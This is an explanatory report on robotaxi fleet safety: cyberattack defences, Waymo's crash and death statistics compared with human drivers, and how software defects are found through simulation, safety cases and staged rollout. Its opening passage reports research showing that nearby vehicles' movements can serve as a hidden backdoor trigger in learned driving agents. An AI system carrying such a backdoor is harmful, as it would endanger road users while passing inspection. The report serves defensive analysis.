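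The movements of nearby vehicles can act as a hidden trigger, as *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, 2025) reports for five research driving agents. An inspector looking for strange stickers or signs would miss such a trigger.

### Have attackers broken into a commercial fleet?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker breaking into a commercial robotaxi fleet's servers or driving software. This is only weak evidence that the fleets are secure, because they are still new and an operator may not discover or disclose a break-in. The cause of the Wuhan outage, for example, is still not public.

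The closest confirmed case involved human drivers. On 1 September 2022, in an attack that Yandex confirmed, attackers placed false bulk orders through Yandex Taxi, a Russian ride-hailing service, and sent dozens of drivers to the same part of Moscow. The traffic jam resembled Walz's prank, but on a busier road. Attackers can therefore target a dispatch system without having access to the vehicles. Human drivers can notice the problem and leave, but a robotaxi leaves only if its software or the operator recognises the problem.

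### What each defence can stop

An operator can protect its updates with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that every car can check. The cars will then reject software from an attacker who has taken over the download server but does not have the key. A signature proves who approved the software, but not that the software is safe. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 would have passed such a check, and so would a model that an insider had corrupted before approval. If an attacker stole the key, the cars would accept forged updates.

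Engineers can also separate the parts of a car that connect to the internet from those that control the steering and brakes. A gateway between them lets through only a short list of permitted messages. In the Jeep, a strict gateway would at least have forced Miller and Valasek to find another weakness. Complete separation is difficult in a robotaxi, because its ADS controls the brakes and also receives maps, updates and advice from outside. A gateway doesn't protect against a misleading sign, because that attack comes through the car's camera.

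If each vehicle has its own keys, an attacker who extracts them from one car can't use them to command the others. The server must also check that users can access only the vehicles they are authorized to use. A faulty check of this kind let the owner of one robot vacuum reach thousands of others. Individual keys give little protection if the attacker controls the central server, which is allowed to communicate with every car. They also don't help if a software flaw lets the attacker in without a key.

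The connection between a car and its human assistants also needs protection. Zhi-Li Zhang and colleagues secured this link for a remotely operated vehicle against attacks that alter data in transit, according to the University of Minnesota's *Researchers urge 'digital guardrails' to protect automated vehicles from cyberattacks*. This keeps an outsider from changing an assistant's answer, but it can't correct a wrong answer sent by the assistant or by someone using the assistant's account. The project also used roadside sensors to detect vehicles that behave strangely. These sensors don't rely on data from the cars, so they can still work if an attacker makes a car report that everything is normal, but they can raise an alarm only after the car has begun to behave strangely.

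Cross-checks between sensors can expose some false images. Lidar can reveal that a painted tunnel is a flat wall, and a stored map can show that a car is leaving its route. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing the camera's information with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors. But a printed command is a physical sign, so lidar will correctly confirm that it is there, and the software must still judge whether it has any authority. Attackers may also deceive two kinds of sensor at once, as earlier experiments did with cameras and lidar.

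Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, found that researchers can rarely prove that such defences work, and that new attacks often get around them. But they also found that studies of attacks rarely show whether the car would do anything dangerous, so a high success rate at fooling one component may overstate the danger to a complete car.

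Onboard limits can reduce the harm after other defences have failed. If the car's own software prevents it from driving into an obstacle that its sensors detect, an attacker on the server can't cause a collision with that obstacle just by sending a command. The low speed limits that Waymo and Tesla set for remotely prompted or steered movements could also help, but only if the car enforces them and the server can't change them. If software updates can replace these onboard limits, an attacker who controls the update channel can remove them.

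Stop commands are harder to limit, because cars must be able to stop at any time. A limit that prevents dangerous movements will normally allow a command to brake or stay still, and one such command could halt a whole fleet in traffic. Operators can't remove the remote stop command, because they need it if they discover a serious defect. They could instead program each car to find a safe place out of traffic before it obeys a remote order to stop, unless its own sensors detect that it must stop immediately. An attacker could still take the fleet out of service, but would have more difficulty blocking the roads.

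## Are robotaxis safer than human drivers, and what does the average leave out?

A fleet can have all the flaws described so far and still hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The evidence clearly suggests that this is true of Waymo's cars on ordinary streets, but it is much weaker for deaths, other companies and rare events that involve many cars at once.

### The crash evidence

Waymo publishes the largest comparison. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 89% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, no matter who caused it. Its cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or 841 crashes avoided. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common, and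 crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common.

The cars did best at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404. Their advantage was smaller in rear-end crashes, where they had 88 compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues, used the same method on the first 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that this study also found the largest reduction at intersections. Waymo's own researchers carried out the study. Outsiders can check its crash counts against the reports that the company must file with NHTSA, but they have to trust Waymo for the mileage.

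Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared robotaxis with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met this standard, even counting doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. The Waymo cars' crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%), and their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

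*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's advantage therefore isn't mainly due to having newer cars than the average driver.

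### How the human benchmark works

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in each county. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the injury crash count for human drivers to account for crashes not reported to the police, which a national estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes.

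That last step is probably justified, but it raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 74% to 82%.

Teoh and colleagues did not correct for crashes that people fail to report, and they used human crash data from each entire urban area. The table shows how much such choices matter. All figures are injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Human drivers (Waymo's benchmark) | Human drivers (Teoh and colleagues) | Waymo cars (Waymo's count) | Waymo cars (Teoh and colleagues) |
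|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0 |
| All areas studied | 3.77 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The two human crash rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of more than five. Unreported crashes can explain only a small part of the gap, and most of the rest presumably comes from the weight Waymo gives to the dense centre of the city. But the two analyses also count Waymo's own crashes differently, and their overall reductions are almost the same. Even a comparison deliberately unfair to Waymo, using its higher count for its own cars and the lower human rate from Teoh and colleagues, shows 55% fewer injury crashes for the cars.

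A simpler mistake, counting crashes instead of the vehicles in them, can reverse the result. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi operator's records cover only its own car in a collision, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. In the United States in 2022, there were 3.3 such vehicles per million miles, but only 1.9 crashes. Comparing a fleet with the lower figure makes it look much worse than it is.

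Excluding freeways doesn't fully account for differences in road type. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so researchers can't correct for this difference. Crashes on slow streets tend to be less severe, which probably helps Waymo most in the comparison of serious injuries.

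Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside who could be hurt. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car had passengers. Empty cars cannot explain the whole gap, because crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, and that measure doesn't depend on whether the car has passengers.

Empty driving also affects the comparison with private cars, because a robotaxi may drive two miles to carry a passenger for one. In California, nearly half of robotaxi miles are empty. If half of all robotaxi miles were empty, the injury crash rate would be 1.34 per million passenger-carrying miles, and the reduction compared with a private car would shrink from 82% to about 64%. Taxis with human drivers also travel empty between customers, so the 82% figure is fairer for comparing robotaxis with them.

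The average human crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has used a model of a sober, attentive driver to test how its cars avoid collisions, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. As Teoh and colleagues point out, beating the human average does not by itself make a fleet safe.

### Fault, and crashes that do not count

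Waymo's safety record looks better when fault is considered. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone hit it from another direction or drove into its path. The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes, which could favour the company.

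Braking for no reason can also contribute to a rear-end crash, and Understanding AI found a couple of crashes where this may have happened. But Waymo's cars don't seem to be rear-ended unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although with only 13 such crashes the difference could be due to chance.

Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and the car stopped in the right lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV driver tried to go around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA but excludes it from the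 injury rate under the company's rules for matching police data.

The crash rate also omits harm that doesn't come from a crash. If a patient had died because of the delayed ambulance in the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's crash rate would not have changed. Crash statistics are therefore a poor measure of the kind of failure that distinguishes a fleet from separate drivers.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

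No comparable crash rate exists for any other operator. US companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate one, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. But its robotaxi service was small, and the company removed nearly all the important details from its crash reports. Zoox, which Amazon owns, reported five injury crashes from August to March, at least some of them with a test driver on board. It is hard to judge safety from either count without knowing how far the cars drove.

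In February 2026 Baidu's Apollo Go said it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. The matching crash data isn't available, because China's government doesn't publish it. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove public posts about robotaxi crashes. The lack of crash reports from Chinese cities is therefore weak evidence that the robotaxis there are safe.

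Waymo's results can't stand in for these companies. Their cars run different software, and any of them might be better or worse.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Injury crashes are common enough to give a reliable rate, but deaths are not. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is r per mile and it drives m miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

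The 95% upper bound is the death rate r at which a fleet would have only a 5% chance of driving m miles without a death. Setting the probability of no deaths, e^(−rm), to 0.05 gives rm ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/m. A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could still have a true rate of up to three per 100 million miles.

Since 2014, the United States has had about 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If the human rate is 1.2, a fleet must drive 250 million miles without a death before the upper bound on its estimated death rate falls to that level. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, made the same argument with a slightly lower human rate and arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. It concluded that companies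 could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

Waymo has now passed 250 million miles, but not without a death. News and crash reports show at least three deaths in crashes involving its driverless cars:

- In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
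- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot. A second car then hit the motorcyclist, who died in hospital. Brad Templeton, a Forbes columnist and former Waymo adviser, judged that Waymo was "apparently not at fault", as Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports.
- In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, and pushed him into a Waymo going the other way. The Waymo had seen him 150 feet ahead and slowed from 24 mph to about 5, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. Police said nobody was at fault.

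The Dallas crash began much like the Cruise crash of 2023, but this time the robotaxi stopped and stayed where it was. The count may have risen since then. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries.

Only the first two deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles, a rate of 0.7 per 100 million miles compared with 1.2 for human drivers. But with two deaths, the upper bound rises from 3/m to about 6.3/m, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, so chance could explain the difference.

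The comparison is also unfair to Waymo. The human rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, whereas the Waymo count includes any death in a crash that involved one of its cars. The study by Teoh and colleagues allows a closer comparison. Excluding freeways, human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance they drove, and they were involved in two. A fleet with the same rate as those human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. This is encouraging, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

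Another approach is to count only deaths that robotaxis caused. There seem to be none, which puts the upper bound on the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the national rate for human drivers. But this count relies on early judgements about fault, and the national rate includes driving on rural roads and freeways, which robotaxis have mostly avoided.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable result. It points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations suggest that the cars would prevent many ordinary fatal crashes, but they can't test for deaths that human drivers would not have caused.

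### What past miles cannot rule out

At the human rate, about 3.2 people would die over Waymo's 270 million miles. A single fleet-wide event that killed ten people could reverse the conclusion drawn from years of driving. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no other deaths, its rate would be 3.7 deaths per 100 million miles, about three times the human rate.

The 3/m bound is of little use for estimating the risk of such an event because it treats each mile as a separate trial. This is reasonable for ordinary crashes, but millions of miles driven in the same week aren't independent trials of a cause that affects every car at once. It is better to count years. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020, and in those six years no event has killed many people. The same formula gives an upper bound of 3/6 per year, or one such event every two years. Even this bound is too low, because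 for most of those years the fleet was too small to cause a disaster on that scale.

Waymo's average also combines many software versions, because a single version rarely covers enough miles for a firm result. But a new release may behave differently from earlier ones, as the school bus defect showed. The fleet drove about 18 million miles while the release with that defect was in broad use. At the average death rate for human drivers, there would be about an 81% chance of no deaths over that distance. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be about one in nine. Deaths are therefore far too infrequent to reveal a bad release before the next one replaces it.

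### When the total falls but some people face more risk

A large average improvement in safety can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers injure 1,000 people over a certain distance, including five children at school buses, while a robotaxi fleet injures 180 people over the same distance, including 15 children at school buses. The fleet causes 82% fewer injuries overall but three times as many to children at school buses.

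Schoolchildren and road workers are the groups most likely to face more danger from robotaxis than the average suggests. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's record of illegally passing school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. This was a rough calculation without published workings, so the factor of ten deserves little weight. According to the AI Incident Database, the 13 Waymos that entered closed freeway work zones in spring 2026 did so at freeway speeds. Waymo reported no injuries from the school bus defect or from the later incidents in closed lanes. The evidence therefore suggests that these groups are exposed to more danger, but it doesn't show a rise in injuries.

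Waymo publishes separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, all of whom seem to be much safer around its cars, but not for children near school buses or people working on the road, so we can't tell whether these groups are also safer. The 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries could hide a problem that affects a few thousand people. Separate figures for encounters with school buses and work zones would be more useful here than adding another hundred million miles to the average.

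People may reasonably object when robotaxis shift risk from one group to another, even if the total risk falls. Unlike a passenger, a child crossing in front of a bus gets no ride in return for the risk and cannot choose which cars come past. But human driving also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, and a city that bans robotaxis to protect one group may leave a larger group in more danger. The best answer is usually to correct the specific behaviour that creates the risk, or to keep the cars out of situations where it occurs until the operator has corrected it.

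### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a line of waiting traffic and quickly crossed the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling in the opposite direction at 17 mph. It braked but hit the child, who fell and then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

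Waymo says the car slowed to 6 mph before the impact and that a human could not have stopped as quickly. If that speed is right, the car had lost about seven-eighths of its kinetic energy by the time it hit the child, which may well have prevented a serious injury.

The car braked quickly, but 17 mph may still have been too fast. The limit was 25, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA also reported a crossing guard, other children and double-parked cars (The Washington Times, 2026). A careful driver might have expected a child to run out and slowed down in advance, while another driver might have been going 25 mph and looking at a phone.

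The crash is therefore weak evidence about whether robotaxis are safer on average. Waymo recorded seven crashes with injured pedestrians through June 2026, when human drivers would have had 93, and one crash more or less would hardly change that comparison. But the average, however good, would not show that the car in this crash behaved well.

But as with the first school bus report, a single crash can be good evidence of a flaw in every car's software. One collision therefore led NHTSA to investigate an estimated 3,067 vehicles. Investigators can usefully study how the whole fleet drives past schools in the morning, without waiting for more children to get hurt.

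### How fast should fleets grow?

A second RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* by Kalra and Groves (2017), argues against waiting for nearly perfect cars. It compared releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures it modelled, early release saved more lives, because people kept dying in ordinary crashes during the wait. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Waymo cites this study to support expanding now.

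Koopman objects that a better average doesn't excuse a hazard the company already knows about. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at school bus times, Waymo refused. Koopman points out that it could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. A person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence. Koopman suggests a similar points system for fleets, which would eventually force a company to stop operating or to avoid the situations it handles badly.

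A reader of Koopman's article replied that robotaxis may be worth having even if they are worse than human drivers in a few rare cases, as long as they save many lives overall. That is a fair argument against a ban, but a weaker one against a limited pause, which would give up only a small part of the benefit.

Even a limited pause could lead to more injury crashes, though. By Waymo's figures, its cars in Austin have 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If people drove themselves during the pause, that would mean about one extra injury crash for every 370,000 miles. The true increase would be smaller, because robotaxis drive some miles empty and nobody would replace those. The city would have to weigh the extra crashes against the danger to children from the illegal passes, which nobody has measured well. Koopman's case is strongest when the pause is short and the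 possible victim is a child on foot.

The risk of a rare, fleet-wide disaster weakens RAND's argument most when the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. At four million miles a week, human drivers would cause about 2.5 deaths a year. A fleet that was 80% safer would save about two lives a year, so an event that killed ten people would offset five years of lives saved. If the fleet was only 10% safer, the same event would offset 40 years. The case for releasing slightly safer cars therefore depends on fleet-wide disasters being extremely rare, which past mileage cannot show. If the cars are as safe as Waymo's seem to be, the case holds even at a much higher risk of disaster.

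A fleet five times as large would save five times as many lives in a normal year, but a shared failure could also kill five times as many people, so growth does not necessarily improve this balance.

Waiting helps only if the company uses the time to find shared flaws. More years of ordinary test driving with a few cars would probably not have exposed the queue of confirmation requests in the San Francisco blackout, because it takes hundreds of cars to overload the staff. Koopman's rule would not have prevented the queue either, unless somebody had already recognised the requests as a hazard. Koopman does ask what other dangers companies have missed that will appear only with expansion, but nobody can learn that from a good average or a list of known defects.

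## How can a defect be found before it reaches the whole fleet?

An operator has several chances to find defects in new software before it reaches every car. Engineers list the hazards, run the software in simulation and on recordings of earlier drives, try it on a closed course and then on streets with a driver on board, and then install it in part of the fleet. Each check misses some kinds of defect, and a release can pass them all and still be dangerous. Since at least 2020, Waymo has required a formal decision before it uses any new version of its software (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, 2020), so it presumably made one before its faulty release of August 2025.

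### Hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it could do. They can find a bad design before anyone has built it. Two international standards cover different parts of this analysis.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a computer that freezes or code that does not meet its specification. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are still unsafe, perhaps because a sensor cannot detect objects through heavy spray or because the designers did not foresee a situation.

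Engineers who look only for malfunctions can miss a dangerous defect. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Nothing in that account suggests that a part had failed. An inspection could have found the sensors, computer and brakes in perfect order even though the car would still drive into a flood.

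ISO 21448 matters most for a learned driving system because a neural network's behaviour comes from training examples, not from written instructions for each situation. If few of those examples contain deep water, the network can run exactly as its developers built it and still respond badly to it. *Risk Management Core* (2023) makes the general point that some risk remains even when a system behaves as specified, so developers must decide in advance how much they will accept.

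Hazard analysis can only cover the hazards that engineers think of. They are also likely to miss harm that comes from two sensible features interacting, as in the school bus case.

Ordinary programming errors are easier to find, and developers of driving software fix many of them. Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined 1,331 fixes to two open-source systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. Common fixes involved path planning, the flow of data between parts of the program, and configuration settings. But the study included only fixes confined to a single file, so it probably under-represents defects that arise between components.

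### Scenario tests in simulation

In a scenario test, engineers simulate a situation, such as a car pulling out of a side street, and have the new software drive through it. Waymo runs each candidate release through a set of scenarios chosen for the operating domain and scores the results for collisions and serious injuries, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Nobody gets hurt in a simulation, so engineers can repeat a near miss thousands of times with small changes. They can also check whether an update has made the software worse at something it used to do well.

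How developers combine test results also matters. Waymo grades these scenarios in groups (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, 2025), so a release could do worse in one scenario and still pass if it does better in the rest of the group, although another of Waymo's checks might catch the problem. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a stricter rule for some tests, in which a single failure is enough to reject the software. That rule would suit school bus scenarios, because handling left turns well doesn't make up for driving past children.

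Testers cannot simulate every variation of every situation, so they often concentrate on the hardest cases and assume that software that passes those will also pass the easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on eight openly available autopilots in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. Four were modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four were end-to-end systems, in which a neural network learns to do most or all of the driving.

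In each test, the autopilot's car had to give way to a vehicle arriving from another road or lane, and could go first only if there was enough room. Going first is safe if both of these conditions hold:

t ≤ a / v and b ≤ f

The time the car needs to reach the point where the two paths meet is t, the arriving vehicle's distance from that point is a, and the arriving vehicle's speed is v. Beyond that point, b is the distance the car needs to stop, and f is the distance to a stationary vehicle ahead. If the car needs four seconds and the other vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second, the shortest safe gap is 60 metres. A gap of 80 metres is easier, so an autopilot that goes safely with a 60-metre gap should also be safe with an 80-metre one.

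Five of the eight autopilots passed a harder case but failed an easier one. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases for the affected types of manoeuvre.

| Autopilot | Design | Failures in easier cases | Failures when switching from waiting to going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 3.9% (lane change) | 0.8–55.4% |
| Autoware | Modular | None found | 16.7–61.2% |
| Carla | Modular | None found | 9.0–47.5% |
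| LGSVL | Modular | None found | 10.5–58.1% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 1.7% (merge), 3.8% (lane change) | 5.1–65.5% |
| MILE | End-to-end | 7.3% (traffic lights) | 9.5–60.3% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 4.2% (merge) | 6.8–71.5% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 4.9% (merge) | 2.5% |

The ranges in the last column cover different manoeuvres, and the worst results were at intersections with yield signs. The ranges exclude manoeuvres that an autopilot could not handle however much room it had. Most of the failures in that column happened close to the limit, where the autopilot overestimated how quickly its car could get across. A tester who concentrates on hard cases will find these. Failures in easier cases are less frequent but more troublesome, because the tester has no reason to look there.

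Small changes could also alter an autopilot's decision for no good reason. LMDrive merged safely in front of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added another car behind that one, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car did not make the merge harder.

Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot currently give strong enough guarantees, and that developers should design autopilots to choose more consistently. They did not test a commercial fleet's software, and the open version of Apollo may differ from what Baidu runs in its robotaxis. But all four end-to-end systems failed in easier cases, compared with one of the four modular systems. This is a reason for caution as companies move towards end-to-end designs.

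Simulated crash counts can also overstate how many defects a test has found. Li and colleagues cite a test method that produced 1,109 accidents, all the fault of the other simulated vehicles. Another produced 52 accidents from only four distinct situations.

The simulator itself may be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. If a simulator is easier to drive in than a real street, it gives engineers false confidence, and if it produces failures that would not happen on the road, they waste time on them. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one kind of match with reality, such as both the sensor images and the car's behavior. A simulation can therefore look very realistic without anyone knowing whether its results hold on the road.

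### Recorded drives, closed courses and supervised driving

Replaying recorded drives partly avoids this problem because the sensor data is real, including glare, dirt on the lens and odd vehicles that a simulator's designers might never think of. Engineers feed a recording to the new software and compare its decisions with those of the old version. Recordings of cars waiting at school buses might have exposed the August 2025 defect, if the new version had chosen to move off while the old one remained stopped.

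When new software is tested on a recorded drive, the traffic in the recording cannot react to it. If the software brakes earlier than the original car did, the driver behind carries on as before, and the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. A closed-loop simulation updates the scene after every decision, so it can follow the consequences. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which the two methods disagreed about which inputs cause failures, so software that passes one still needs to be tested with the other.

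Engineers can also connect the car's real computer to a simulated street, which may reveal software that runs too slowly on that hardware. On a closed course, they can test the car with real brakes, tyres and sensors, using dummies in place of pedestrians. This is a good way to find physical problems, such as a longer stopping distance on a wet surface. But each run takes time, and the course contains only what somebody has put there. For example, the taxis that Arnold and Toner imagined had passed a track test before they encountered the posters on the buses.

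In supervised driving, the software drives on real streets with a trained person ready to intervene. This finds the common difficulties of a new city, such as an unusual junction or a badly painted lane. It will usually miss rare defects because the test fleet is small. When the driver takes over, engineers must also estimate what the car would have done next.

A driver on board can hide problems that appear only when a fleet is driverless. Elon Musk said that the San Francisco blackout had not affected Tesla's robotaxis, but Smart Cities Dive points out that those cars had human drivers. A driver can deal with a dark traffic light, so a supervised fleet may never send the requests that overwhelmed Waymo's staff.

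### The safety case

After these tests, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. A safety case sets out the argument for release. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that its system is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver.

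The main claim is usually that the system poses no unreasonable risk, a definition of safety that UN and EU rules also use, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones, for example that the car stops for school buses, and support each with evidence. Work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can supply much of that evidence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the argument as a whole. It calls for developers to show why their evidence supports the claim of safety, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular tests.

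Waymo's safety case has twelve branches, on subjects including cybersecurity, predicted collisions, traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, and monitoring cars already on the road. A committee of senior managers reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board then decides. The company applies the same approach to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

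Different people write the safety case and develop the tests, and a further reviewer checks for bias. This is a sensible precaution, but they all work inside the company. Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, also leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo assesses before a release, but not what results it requires.

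### The arithmetic of staged rollout

Waymo can approve software without sending it to every car at once. It can limit the release to certain conditions, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide that mileage among cities and introduce the software in stages, with extra monitoring at the start.

Suppose a defect appears once per million miles on average. By the formula used earlier for deaths, the chance that it appears at least once in 3 million miles is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A test group of 200 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, covers 30,000 miles a day and needs 100 days to reach that distance. A fleet of 4,000 cars, slightly smaller than Waymo's in November 2026, needs only five days, but the defect would be expected to appear three times on public roads in that time.

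The test group also produces three expected events if it drives the full 3 million miles, because the expected number depends on the total distance, not the number of cars. Staging reduces harm mainly by limiting the number of events after the first. If the operator then takes 38 days to understand the problem and decide on a correction, as Waymo did in the school bus case, the 200 cars will drive another 1.1 million miles and have about one more event, while the 4,000 cars would drive 22.8 million miles and have about 23 more.

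An operator is unlikely to hold back every release for 100 days. The table shows what a four-week stage with 200 cars would find, and how long each group would need for a 95% chance of seeing the defect.

| Defect appears once per | Chance that 200 cars meet it in four weeks | Time for 200 cars to reach 95% | Time for 4,000 cars to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | Over 99.9% | 10 days | Half a day |
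| 1 million miles | 57% | 100 days | 5 days |
| 10 million miles | 8% | 2.7 years | 50 days |
| 100 million miles | 0.8% | 27 years | 1.4 years |

Engineers must also notice the defect, and a single event may not reveal it. Waymo's engineers identified the school bus defect while analysing an increased rate of illegal passes, according to the recall report that NHTSA published. An increase in an existing mistake is harder to detect than a new kind of mistake. If cars already make a certain mistake once per million miles and a new release doubles the rate, the test group can expect six mistakes in 100 days instead of three. But the old software would also make six or more mistakes in about one in twelve such periods by chance.

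Staging therefore works best against defects that appear often, are easy to recognise and affect one vehicle at a time. The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024 would have been obvious on the first few machines. A defect that appears once per 10 million miles will probably go unseen in a four-week stage, and will then appear about every 17 days across the whole fleet.

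### The right miles

Even a 3-million-mile test shows little about how the cars respond to school buses if it takes place in July. A 100-day test that began on 1 June would end on 9 September, and schools would be closed for most of it. Lit fireworks are even more seasonal. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that a Waymo drove over a lit firework and caught fire around 4 July 2026. The next good opportunity to test a correction on the street may be a year away.

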